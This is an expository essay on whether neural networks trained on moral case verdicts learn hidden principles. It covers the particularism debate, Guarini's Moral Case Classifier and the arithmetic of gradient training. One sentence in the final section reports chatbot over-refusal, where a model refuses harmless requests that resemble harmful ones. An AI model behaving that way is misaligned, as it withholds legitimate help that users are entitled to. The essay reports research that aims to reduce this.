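# Whether neural networks trained on moral cases extract hidden principles

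## Moral cases, principles and what a network is trained to do

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions written for that task. Researchers can train one on moral judgments by giving it descriptions of acts, each with a label such as "permissible" or "wrong". After enough of these, the network labels acts that were not among the examples. It may have come to follow a moral rule even though nobody gave it one. If the people who supplied the labels shared a prejudice, the rule may include that prejudice in a form that nobody can find and delete.

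Take four verdicts about lying:

- A mechanic tells a customer that a sound set of brakes needs replacing. Wrong.
- A doctor tells a gravely ill patient that he is recovering, to keep his spirits up. Wrong.
- A householder tells a Gestapo officer that nobody is hiding in the attic. Permissible.
- A woman tells her brother that she is busy on Saturday, when in fact she is arranging his surprise party. Permissible.

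Each of these is a case verdict, a judgment on one described act, given without a rule. Suppose a network trains on these four and a few thousand like them, and then answers "wrong" when given the case of a job applicant who lies about having a degree. Its verdicts may follow a rule like "a lie is wrong if the person deceived has a fair claim to the truth". The rule "lies told in the course of one's job are wrong, and other lies are fine" fits the four verdicts equally well, but it would permit the applicant's lie. Either rule would be an explicit principle if someone wrote it down, and people could then read and amend it. If the network's verdicts follow a rule that nobody stated, that rule is an implicit, or hidden, principle.

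### Casuistry, generalism and particularism

Casuistry, which long predates neural networks, is the practice of settling a new moral case by comparing it with cases on which the verdict is already clear. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991), Albert Jonsen describes how the casuist places the new case in a series of similar ones and decides it by its likenesses to and differences from a paradigm case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* distinguishes moderate casuistry, which applies established principles to cases, from radical casuistry, on which principles only summarise verdicts that people have already reached. Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, and critics object that without some prior principle nothing determines which resemblances matter. A network trained on verdicts alone starts roughly where the radical casuist does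 and faces the same difficulty.

In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) gives a practical reason for preferring cases. In the mid-1970s he worked with a commission that the US Congress set up to advise on experiments with human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. They came close to agreement on nearly every recommendation, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. When they later asked which principles justified their recommendations, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. Toulmin came to suspect that the appeal to principles had added nothing. The story is good evidence that people can agree about cases while disagreeing about principles. It is weaker evidence that no principle guided them, since they might all have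 followed one that none of them had put into words.

Generalism is the view that moral thought depends on principles. *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents one argument for generalism in order to reject it. The argument starts from the fact that an act is wrong because of other features it has, such as deceiving someone or causing pain. A good judge notices those features and reaches a verdict from them. According to the argument, the judge can do this only by knowing, at least implicitly, regularities that connect the features with the verdicts, and a moral principle specifies such a regularity. If the argument is sound, a network that judged new cases well would have to be following some principle, and the only open question would be which one.

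Particularism denies that moral thought depends on principles. Dancy, its leading defender, accepts that a few true principles may exist but holds that a good judge does not need them. He argues mainly from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of willingly telling the truth to a Gestapo agent, which would be regrettable even if the truth concerned only the time of day. On Dancy's account, an experienced judge carries from case to case a sense of the various differences a feature can make. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers use in many ways without a core meaning that covers them all.

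Particularists and casuists both think written principles work poorly in practice, and much of the hope for training on cases comes from the same complaints. Toulmin describes a disabled woman who ran a telephone answering service from her bedside because her benefits did not cover her rent and food. The local Social Security office cut her benefits and ordered her to repay part of what she had received. She later took her own life. Other principles fail because they are too vague to settle a case. In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras asks what the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn are. The answer depends on whether one values life as such, freedom from pain, or some idea of human dignity, and the phrase does not help anyone choose among them.

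A more positive argument is also available, that moral knowledge was never a matter of stated rules. In *Rules*, Churchland compares it with skill at basketball, where a novice could memorise 10,000 rules and still not find the relevant one in time to pass the ball. He also describes an aunt who lost all language after a stroke but went on comforting tearful children and sharing out pastries fairly. He is arguing against the idea that people consult rules when they act morally. Sharing pastries fairly is still regular behaviour, and a rule may describe it whether or not the aunt could state one.

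So a network trained on verdicts might learn exceptions that no drafter of rules would have thought of, though this depends on the verdicts. If it were trained on the past decisions of that Social Security office, it would learn to cut the woman's benefits too.

### Total and contributory standards

People can mean two different things by a principle such as "killing is wrong". The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in work published in 2013, explains the difference with two imaginary people, Jack and Jill. Suppose Jill kills Jack in self-defence. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, it has no exceptions: from the principle and the fact that Jill killed Jack it follows that she did wrong, and no further fact can undo the deduction, including the fact that he was attacking her. If it is a contributory standard, it gives only the direction in which killing counts. The killing counts against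 what Jill did, the self-defence counts in its favour, and if the self-defence outweighs the killing, she acted permissibly. (Other writers call total standards "absolute" and contributory ones "pro tanto".)

Contributory standards can be strong or weak. Under a strong standard, a feature always counts by the same amount. Under a weak one, which Guarini prefers, the amount can vary from case to case, but the feature always counts in the same direction. A holist denies that even the direction is fixed, and could hold that killing a murderous attacker does not count against the act at all. This gives the same verdict on Jill as the contributory standard does, so her case alone cannot show which view is correct.

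Total standards are hard to tell from contributory ones for a similar reason. Arras imagines a Dr Jones who lies to a patient to cheer him up. He points out that if we conclude Dr Jones did wrong simply because lying to patients is wrong, we leave out an opposing principle that Dr Jones would appeal to, that doctors should do their patients good. In American medical ethics the patient's right to decide now usually prevails over that principle, but only after a long struggle. If a network were trained on that profession's verdicts, almost all the lies to patients in its training data would be labelled "wrong". The labels would look the same whether the profession was applying an exceptionless rule or weighing two considerations, one of which regularly outweighed the other.

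### What training does

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules, and Guarini trained his network with that suggestion in mind. (Whether anyone can learn from cases that share no pattern is a separate dispute.) The network consists of units, each holding a number, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Eight input units take in the description of a case, coded as numbers. They feed a hidden layer, a group of 24 units between the input and the output. These hidden units feed a single output unit, whose target is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

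The cases involve Jack or Jill, killing or allowing to die, six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives each description one phrase at a time. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' previous state, so the network can combine "kills" with the "Jill" that came before it. There are 192 connections (8 × 24) from input to hidden units alone, and nobody sets their weights by hand.

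Training sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values that give worthless verdicts. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. If the label is −1 and the output is 0.2, the gap is 1.2. One common kind of loss squares this gap to get 1.44, then averages the squared gaps over all the training cases. The training procedure changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss contains no term for lying, harm or any moral principle, and matching a mistaken label lowers it just as much as matching a correct one.

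A network can also reach a low loss by memorisation, which means fitting each training case in a way that does not carry over to others. To check for this, researchers keep some labelled cases, called held-out test cases, out of the training and try the network on them afterwards. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, which reverses the usual proportion and makes the test fairly demanding. A network's generalisation is the verdicts it gives on cases outside its training, together with the regularity they follow. However, if held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases, as Guarini's did, they have the same gaps, and a good score on cases about Jack and Jill is little evidence of how the network would treat a case with an unfamiliar motive.

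Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually learn about morals in more than one stage. Their developers first train them on an enormous body of text. Someone can then train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps a few thousand case verdicts. This further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts weights that the earlier text has already shaped. So even when researchers fine-tune a language model on verdicts and give it no rule, the earlier text will have included sentences like "lying is wrong" many times.

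### Three readings of the claim

Someone who says that a network has extracted a principle from its training cases may mean any of these:

- (a) The network gives some verdict on every new case.
- (b) A short rule describes those verdicts.
- (c) Something inside the network represents that rule and produces the verdicts.

Reading (a) is trivial. Guarini's output unit produces a number for any input, even before training. Unless the designers add randomness, the same description always gets the same number, so one could in theory list every possible description with its verdict. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. It follows that a similar list, pairing complete descriptions of acts with verdicts, would give true generalisations without exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral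 Generalism* (2016), both sides of the debate generally agree that these generalisations are not principles, because they are enormously long, include irrelevant facts and explain nothing. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the example of an act taking place east of Hollywood, a fact that a complete description would include and a principle should leave out.

Reading (b) can easily be false, as a simple count shows. If acts are described by four yes-or-no features (whether the act deceives someone, whether it profits the agent, whether it prevents harm, and whether the other person has consented), there are 16 possible descriptions and 2^16, or 65,536, ways of marking each one "wrong" or "permissible". Only eight of these follow a rule that depends on a single feature. One way to spell out contributory standards in their strong form is to say that each feature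 counts for or against an act by a fixed amount, and the verdict depends on whether the total passes some threshold. Only 1,882 of the 65,536 ways, fewer than 3 per cent, fit a standard of this kind, so we would learn something substantial about a network by finding that its verdicts fit one. We would learn much less by finding that they fit the weak form, because if nothing limits how the amounts vary, it excludes little except verdicts that go against every feature present.

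Evidence for reading (b) has to come from new cases. Väyrynen notes that if "it is wrong to harm others" only summed up past harmings, it would not support the claim that a further harming would be wrong. Similarly, a rule fitted to the training verdicts does not support claims about new cases until it predicts verdicts on held-out cases. The most useful held-out cases are those on which rival rules disagree, like the applicant with the false degree.

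Reading (c) concerns the network's internal workings. A thrown stone follows a law that nothing in the stone represents. A network's verdicts might likewise fit a rule through the combined effect of many partial associations, none of which amounts to the rule. Guarini recorded the activity of his network's hidden units for all 326 cases and found that the direction of greatest variation neatly separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. That is suggestive, but the output unit works from the hidden units, so any network that has learned the task must separate the two groups there somehow. The finding shows where the verdict is represented, but not what rule, if any, led to it. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) goes further and reads the network's arrangement of cases as structured by implicit reasons, while granting that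 the network cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to anyone. This view seems to fall between (b) and (c).

To establish (c), researchers would need to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the rule, alter it, and see the verdicts change as the rule predicts. The result matters to anyone who wants to correct the network, because if one internal pattern represents "lies told in the course of one's job are wrong", changing that pattern could correct every verdict that depends on it. If only (b) holds, there may be no single pattern to change.

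## Whether learning from cases requires a pattern

A child sees a limited number of right and wrong acts while growing up, and then judges acts unlike any she has seen. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that she could not do this unless right acts had something in common, and that whatever they have in common gives us a moral principle. They were writing about people, but the argument would apply equally to neural networks. If it is sound, any network that judges new cases well has found a principle, whether or not anyone can state it.

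### The argument from finite learning

The three philosophers begin with a broken promise. Someone breaks a promise, and we judge that she did wrong. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, then return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died because she broke it. Particularists can accept all of this, but they deny that any "codifiable pattern" leads from the descriptions to the verdicts. The phrase comes from a sentence in the chapter that Dabbagh quotes in *Moral Reasons* (2006).

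The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument against them in roughly these steps:

1. Two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some natural (that is, non-moral) way.
2. So each right act has a full natural description, N1 or N2 or N3 and so on, such that any act fitting that description is right.
3. There may be infinitely many such descriptions. People learn the word "right" from finitely many acts, and yet they apply it competently to new ones.
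4. They could do this only by latching on to something that the descriptions have in common.
5. A true statement that connects this common feature with rightness is a moral principle.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first two steps. They yield only an endless list, which neither side counts as a principle, so the argument depends mostly on step 4.

A small calculation supports part of that step. If acts are described by four yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible descriptions. Suppose a learner knows the verdicts on 12 of them. The remaining four can be marked "wrong" or "permissible" in 2^4, or 16, ways. If the verdicts followed no pattern, so that each of these ways was equally likely, she would have only a 50% chance of judging a new description correctly. A learner who gets nearly all of several hundred new cases right has therefore picked up something that connects the new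 cases with the old.

Step 4 is a stronger claim than this. The learner may have picked up a feature that merely happens to accompany rightness in the cases people usually meet. She also needs to succeed only on the cases she meets, whereas the list in step 2 covers every possible act. And right acts might share a feature that we can describe only in moral terms, such as being fair. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that a word like "right" applies to an act because of how things are, so the common feature must be natural. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the opposite view, that right acts may share no natural feature, but concludes only that their objection is weaker than it first appears.

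### Dancy's reply from prototypes

Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), published a year before the chapter it answers. He disputes the inference that learning from examples requires a kind of similarity that only a generalist could accept. He draws on prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch put forward in the 1970s. According to this theory, people learn the word "bird" by learning properties typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers. Penguins do not fly and some chicks have no feathers, but each has enough of the typical properties to count as a bird. Dancy suggests that someone could likewise learn "right" from properties typical of right acts, even if no property belonged to all of them.

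The example is not ideal, because birds do share something, a common ancestor. Still, people learned the word for thousands of years without knowing this, so a learner can learn a category without identifying what unites its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, about whether "right" resembles "bird" in the way Dancy needs. A particularist can reply that lying, stealing and even killing are sometimes right, and that they seem to have nothing in common with rescuing a child from a pond. This makes the comparison plausible but does not establish it.

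It is also unclear whether prototypes get rid of principles. Suppose a learner has one prototype of a wrong act, which deceives someone, profits the agent and prevents no harm, and one of a permissible act, which deceives no one, brings the agent no profit and prevents harm. She judges each new act by counting the features on which it differs from each prototype and choosing the nearer. A lie to the Gestapo officer deceives him, brings no profit and prevents harm. It differs from the wrong prototype on two features and from the permissible one on only one, so she judges it permissible. But deception always brings an act one step nearer to the wrong prototype and takes it one step further from the permissible one, whatever else is true of the act, which makes it a contributory standard in the strong form. The same holds if she uses squared distance instead of counting, because the difference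 between the two distances is still a sum with a separate term for each feature.

Dancy would do better with several prototypes for each verdict. A learner's prototypes of what to avoid might be an ordinary lie and, in a bluffing game, a player who spoils the evening by announcing her cards. Her prototypes of what to do might be an ordinary truthful remark and, in the game, a clever bluff, which can make the game more fun for everyone. Deception then counts against an act outside the game and in favour of it inside, as holism about reasons allows, but this is still a pattern that can be stated in one sentence.

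Generalists make the same point about holism as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they note that Kant seems to have held a holist view. On this view, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that happens to fit the cases would be a "cosmic accident". This may be a good reason to doubt that the principle explains anything, but it matters little for learning, since a network can pick up an accidental regularity as easily as a deep one.

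A learner might even do without prototypes and just remember cases. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, describe MoralDM, an existing computer model of moral judgment that compared each new case with every case it had stored. They thought this would not work with a memory as large as a human's, and tested a version that retrieved similar cases more selectively. A system like the original MoralDM can judge new cases by comparing them with old ones, so its success does not prove that it has stored a generalisation drawn from the old cases. But it still needs a general method for deciding which old case is most similar.

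### Churchland on moral knowledge as skill

Churchland reaches a view close to Dancy's from the study of the brain. Churchland (1998) sketched an account of moral learning, moral conflict and moral progress in terms of neural networks. In his later essay on rules, he explains the idea with an imaginary network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 units for the image, 80 in the middle and five at the top, one for each emotion. Each image unit connects to all 80 middle units, making 327,680 connections. Experience tunes the strengths of these connections until the network responds almost only to the shape of the mouth and eyebrows.

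He thinks that people see moral situations in a similar way. A pupil notices Johnny trying to take a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael, and within a second her brain matches the scene to a prototype of theft and she tells Johnny off. She may be mistaken, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. On this view, her moral wisdom literally consists of the strengths of the connections between her neurons, and she has neither a list of rules to look up nor the time to do so.

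If Churchland is right, competent people need not consult moral sentences, which supports Dancy. But Churchland also describes the prototypes as general, and says the networks fit each particular experience under them. His face network discards most of the information in the image, which helps only because happy faces resemble one another in what remains. So the skill he describes depends on patterns in the cases, as Dancy's opponents hold, though nobody has to put those patterns into words.

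### Patterns too long to state

Step 5 of the argument defines a pattern as a principle, and particularists can object to that definition. A real, learnable pattern might still take a thousand pages to write down. Guarini addresses this with the term "surveyable". *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) defines a surveyable standard as one of restricted length and complexity. In Guarini's 2013 work, a standard is surveyable if someone could use it as a premise when working out what to do.

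Whether a contributory standard is surveyable depends on its qualifications, which Guarini sorts into two kinds. The first, which he calls enablers and disablers, determine whether a feature counts as a reason. For instance, if a promise has become impossible to keep, having made it may no longer count against breaking it. The second, which he calls amplifiers and attenuators, change only how much a feature counts. Planning a killing in advance makes it worse when the planners are bank robbers. But when an army defending its country plans how to fight within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad by keeping it from getting out of hand.

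We can still state a weak contributory standard when the list of amplifiers and attenuators is too long to state, because the standard gives only the direction in which a feature counts. If the list of enablers and disablers is too long, we can say only that the feature sometimes counts against an act and sometimes does not, which does not help anyone decide what to do. Guarini grants that a true description of when the feature counts might still exist. He would call it a principle in a stipulated sense, but not a standard.

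Other generalists have tried to show that the pattern must be manageable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge that starts from practical wisdom, the ability to judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances. They hold that nobody could have this ability unless only finitely many considerations could serve as reasons, with finitely many conditions affecting them in regular ways. Critics reply that real moral skill is more modest and may fail in utterly novel circumstances. For trained networks, the critics' position seems stronger. A good score on held-out cases shows that a network can handle cases from the same source as its training data, which requires regularity only among those cases.

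Dabbagh uses Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game" to take a position between the two camps. He rejects the idea that fixed patterns settle in advance how we should apply a moral word, but thinks that patterns emerge as people go on using it. Guarini also thinks there may be a middle position. A mathematical description of a network might show that some features have strong tendencies to count one way, and that nothing could master the task without them, even though any list of their exceptions would be too long to use. He raises this only as a possibility, and says there is no reason to believe it is true of the network he trained.

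### The Moral Case Classifier

That network, which Guarini named the Moral Case Classifier, is the small one with 24 hidden units. It learned from 59 cases about Jack and Jill and received each case one phrase at a time. Guarini had already used networks in 2006 to study how someone might revise the verdict on a case. He tried two ways of training the Moral Case Classifier. In one, the target output stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In the other, the network had to produce a running verdict as the phrases arrived. The running verdict always made training faster, and some networks could not learn without it, so he used it in all the experiments that follow.

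Several of the cases come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. She imagined that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who needs your kidneys to stay alive. She held that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some critics answer that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini follows these critics, labeling it permissible to allow someone to die to escape an imposed burden but impermissible to kill someone for the same reason.

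He then looked at what the trained network did with these features separately and together.

| Case | Verdict of the network |
|---|---|
| "Jack kills Jill" or "Jill kills Jack", with nothing added | Impermissible |
| Jill does something unspecified to Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results | Permissible |
| Killing that brings freedom from an imposed burden (4 training and 33 test cases) | Impermissible in all 37 |
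| Allowing a death that brings freedom from an imposed burden (4 training and 33 test cases) | Permissible in all 37 |

Guarini had not directly trained the network on the bare killings. To represent the unspecified act, he used a sort of blank, an input pattern that the network had never received. The first two results suggest that killing counts against an act and that freedom from a burden counts in favour of it. When both are present, the output is impermissible, so killing must outweigh freedom from a burden.

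The blank isn't fully neutral, because the network's weights still turn an unfamiliar pattern into some signal, and the pattern may happen to resemble the one for "allows to die". The result would be more convincing if Guarini had tried many different blanks and the verdict had stayed the same.

A holist could also accept every verdict in the table and still reject Guarini's reading of it. Perhaps killing and freedom each count when they occur alone, but form an indivisible whole when they occur together, and the whole counts against the act. The verdicts cannot rule this out, so Guarini turned to the hidden units.

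### Distances in the hidden layer

Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units. We can treat these 24 numbers as the coordinates of a point, and ask whether the point for a given case lies nearer to the permissible cases or to the impermissible ones. Guarini measured this with Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group is spread. In one dimension, it is the distance from a point to the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose group A has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while group B has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 6 is nearer to B on a ruler (4 units away, against 6). Its Mahalanobis distance from A is 6/3 = 2, and from B it is 4/1 = 4, so by this measure it is nearer to A. With more dimensions, the formula also allows for the ways in which the coordinates vary together:

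D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the point, μ is the average of the group, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

Guarini discusses a case of killing to escape an imposed burden, which the network classified as impermissible even though its Mahalanobis distance to the permissible cases was smaller than to the impermissible ones. He explains this by the network's two stages of weights, one leading into the hidden units and one leading from them to the output. He suggests that killing counts against the act and freedom counts in its favour at both stages, but that freedom counts for more in the hidden layer and killing for more at the output. Because each factor keeps its direction but varies in how much it counts, he infers weak contributory standards instead of strong ones.

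He also found that features had gradual effects on where a case lay. Along the direction of greatest variation, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, and cases with more of these features lay further that way. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved a case the other way. Permissible cases that brought freedom from a burden or saved many innocent lives scored high along another direction, and those with both features scored higher still. When someone killed to escape a burden, the killing and the freedom each shifted the case in the direction they usually do elsewhere, which would be hard to explain if the combination acted as an indivisible whole.

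The evidence counts mainly against an extreme kind of holism, on which a combination of features acts as a single unit. Guarini argues that nobody could learn under such a view, because a learner could infer nothing about one combination from the verdict on another and would have to store every case separately. Dancy does not hold this view, since he allows that a feature can have a default direction, so that killing counts against an act unless something in the situation changes that. A network in which killing generally counts against an act fits both his view and Guarini's. To distinguish the two views, someone would have to replace "allows to die" with "kills" in every case and check whether the output ever moved towards "permissible".

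When Guarini argues against Dancy himself, he relies on human judgments of similarity. A man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people behind him can get out only by killing him. In a second version they need only wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to move. The killing resembles the wounding more than it resembles the request. Guarini explains this by saying that killing counts against the act even when saving the others outweighs it. That is plausible for the cave, but Dancy can agree that killing counts against the act there, as it does by default, and deny that it does so everywhere.

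The distance measurement is also sensitive to how spread out each group is. In the example with groups A and B, the point at 6 comes out nearer to A only because A is so spread out, and the killing case may lie "closer" to the permissible cases for the same reason. Guarini says he would accept a better measure and that contributory standards are compatible with many measures. But his claim that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer depends on this one. Along the direction of greatest variation, the killing case lies on the impermissible side, which matches the output.

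The network has only 57 units, and Guarini chose the phrases it could receive. A phrase like "freedom from an imposed burden" already picks out what matters morally in a situation, and particularists think picking this out is the part of moral judgment that takes the most skill. He acknowledges a related limit using two cases, one of rape and one of enslavement. A person may see that both violate someone's autonomy, but the descriptions share no phrase, so a network like his would have no basis for connecting them.

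The labels are a more serious problem. If Guarini decided which acts were permissible by weighing considerations for and against, his verdicts already had a roughly additive structure, and a network that learned them would probably reproduce it. Training on running verdicts may have reinforced this by rewarding the network for judging cases part by part. To test this, the same network could be trained on labels in which killing counts against an act in most cases but in favour of it when the killing ends extreme suffering. Networks with a hidden layer can learn such reversals. If the classifier learned this one, the contributory standards that Guarini found would be evidence about his labels more than about how networks learn.

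## How gradient training turns verdicts into generalisations

Following the arithmetic of training helps separate what Guarini's labels contributed from what learning contributed. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described earlier. In a very small network, a reader can work out by hand how the network generalises from two verdicts on lies to lies in general, and how it picks up a false principle in the process.

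### The loss and the update rule

The squared gap described earlier is one kind of loss. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers more often use cross-entropy. Let yᵢ be 1 if the label on case i is "wrong" and 0 if it is "permissible", and let pᵢ be the probability that the network assigns to "wrong". The loss over all the training cases is

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

For any one case, one of the two terms in the loss is zero. If the label is "wrong", the case adds 0.11 to the loss when the network gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

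Each step of training then changes the weights w by this rule:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (In practice, trainers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of cases at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.)

Every case passes through the same weights, so a step that corrects one verdict usually alters others. Let f(x) be the network's score for case x, the number that it converts into a probability. After one small step, the score of a new case x′ changes by about

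Δf(x′) ≈ η Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(x′)

The term yᵢ − pᵢ is the gap between the label and the prediction on training case i. The last term is the overlap between two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. The overlap is large if the same weights raise the score of both cases. If it is zero, training on one case does not change the other's score, and if it is negative, the other's score moves in the opposite direction. The formula is accurate to first order, meaning it ignores effects that shrink with the square of the learning rate.

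Researchers have used this overlap to study many kinds of networks. *Stiffness* (2019) measures how much a training step on one example lowers the loss on another, and shows that this amounts to the overlap between the gradients of their losses. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one example on another into the prediction gap, the similarity of the two examples, and a normalisation term that converts changes in score into changes in probability. The same analysis applies to fine-tuning a language model. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Danica Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, overlaps measured early in fine-tuning are a fair guide to which verdicts will change together.

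### Two lies and a false principle

Suppose a network has no hidden layer and only three inputs: whether the act is a lie, whether it involves a friend, and whether it involves a stranger. The network adds the weights of the features present to get a score f, then converts f into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Its training data are two cases, a lie to a friend (1, 1, 0) and a lie to a stranger (1, 0, 1), both labelled "wrong".

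All three weights start at zero, so the network gives each case a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The gap on each case is therefore 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, each case adds 0.5 to the weight of every feature it contains. "Lie" occurs in both cases, so its weight rises to 1.0, while the weights for "friend" and "stranger" rise to 0.5 each.

A lie to a colleague, who is neither a friend nor a stranger, now has a score of 1.0 and a 0.73 probability of being wrong. The network was never trained on this case, but it overlaps with both training cases. An act that merely involves a friend, such as having lunch with one, overlaps with only one training case and has a probability of 0.62. The network has acquired a contributory standard on which involving a friend counts against an act.

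Longer training on the same two cases makes this worse. The three weights keep growing in the ratio 2:1:1, and by the time the network assigns 0.99 to both training cases, it assigns 0.82 to lunch with a friend. The loss is then close to zero and does not reflect this mistake.

A contrast case removes the false principle. If the training data also include lunch with a friend, labelled "permissible", that case subtracts 0.5 from the weight of "friend" in the first step and brings it back to zero. "Stranger" needs a contrast case of its own, such as giving directions to a stranger. These are the probabilities of "wrong" after one step:

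| Case | Two lies only | With the friend contrast | With both contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to a friend | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lie to a stranger | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Lie to a colleague | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lunch with a friend | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Directions to a stranger | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A designer could remove the false principle without new cases by penalising the total size of the weights. If the penalty adds up their absolute values, putting all the weight on "lie" fits the two lies with the smallest penalty. But this works only because "lie" happens to occur in both cases. Unlike contrast cases, the penalty contains no information about whether friends matter morally.

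Chatbots make a similar mistake, called over-refusal, when they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses over-refusal with the equation for how training on one prompt affects another, and proposes a contrastive training method to reduce it.

In a network with hidden layers, the overlap between two cases depends on which weights affect each one, not on whether their descriptions share a phrase. In a language model, earlier training has already shaped those weights. Forging a reference and lying about a degree share few words, but training on a verdict about one could still change the network's verdict on the other. Guarini's network could not have connected such cases, as he acknowledged about rape and enslavement. False principles are also harder to foresee in a network with hidden layers, because nobody can tell from the descriptions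 which cases overlap.

### Verdicts without a pattern

In the lying example, the shared feature gets the largest weight because the two gradients add up there. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, propose that this is the main reason networks generalise. They illustrate it with two sets of four training cases. In the first set, every case has its own feature and a shared feature that always agrees with the label. In the second, the shared feature is blank. Training on the first set moves the shared weight four times as fast as each of the others, so it ends up at 0.8 and the others at 0.2. The network then outputs −0.8 for a fifth case that has an unfamiliar feature of its own and a target of −1. After training on the second set, it outputs 0 for that case, although it fits the four training cases just as well. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe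 training on the second set as fitting the examples on a "case-by-case" basis.

The explanation probably works best for the early part of training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once a network classifies the ordinary cases correctly, the gaps between its outputs and the correct labels shrink for those cases, and a few difficult cases supply most of the gradient. These difficult cases are the least likely to share a pattern with the rest.

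Large networks can also fit labels that have no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all the labels with random ones. One of their networks, with about 1.65 million weights, matched the random labels on every training photograph. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, about the same as guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on new photographs, depending on the settings. Training on random labels was only modestly slower.

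Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples described by d numbers. So 2,020 weights are enough to fit any verdicts on 1,000 different acts described by 20 numbers, including verdicts chosen by tossing a coin.

These results refute the claim that training inevitably condenses verdicts into a principle, but they leave open how often it does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the random-label experiments show only that a network's size and design are not enough to explain why it generalises, not that it cannot generalise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels sometimes helps a network with a later task, because the network learns structure in the photographs themselves. A network trained on random moral verdicts might similarly learn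 which kinds of act tend to occur together, but it would learn nothing about which of them are wrong.

### Rules with exceptions

Real moral verdicts probably follow some pattern most of the time and depart from it either because the pattern has real exceptions or because the people who supplied the labels made mistakes. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) represents this mixture mathematically as labels that follow a rule, except for an adjustable share that are random.

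Experiments with arithmetic show how a network can learn both a general rule and individual answers that break it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to this sum, 5485, and to nearly all the other falsely labelled sums, although the training data gave only false answers for them. By the end of training the models reproduced almost all the false answers and still solved almost all new sums correctly.

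If moral training went the same way, a network would at first apply the general rule even to training cases with mistaken verdicts. It would later reproduce those mistakes while still applying the rule to new cases, so it would matter a good deal when the trainers stopped. But the order may vary. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also about arithmetic, reports that networks often memorised false labels faster than correct ones very early in training. Arithmetic also has an exact rule that covers every case, and it is disputed whether morality has one.

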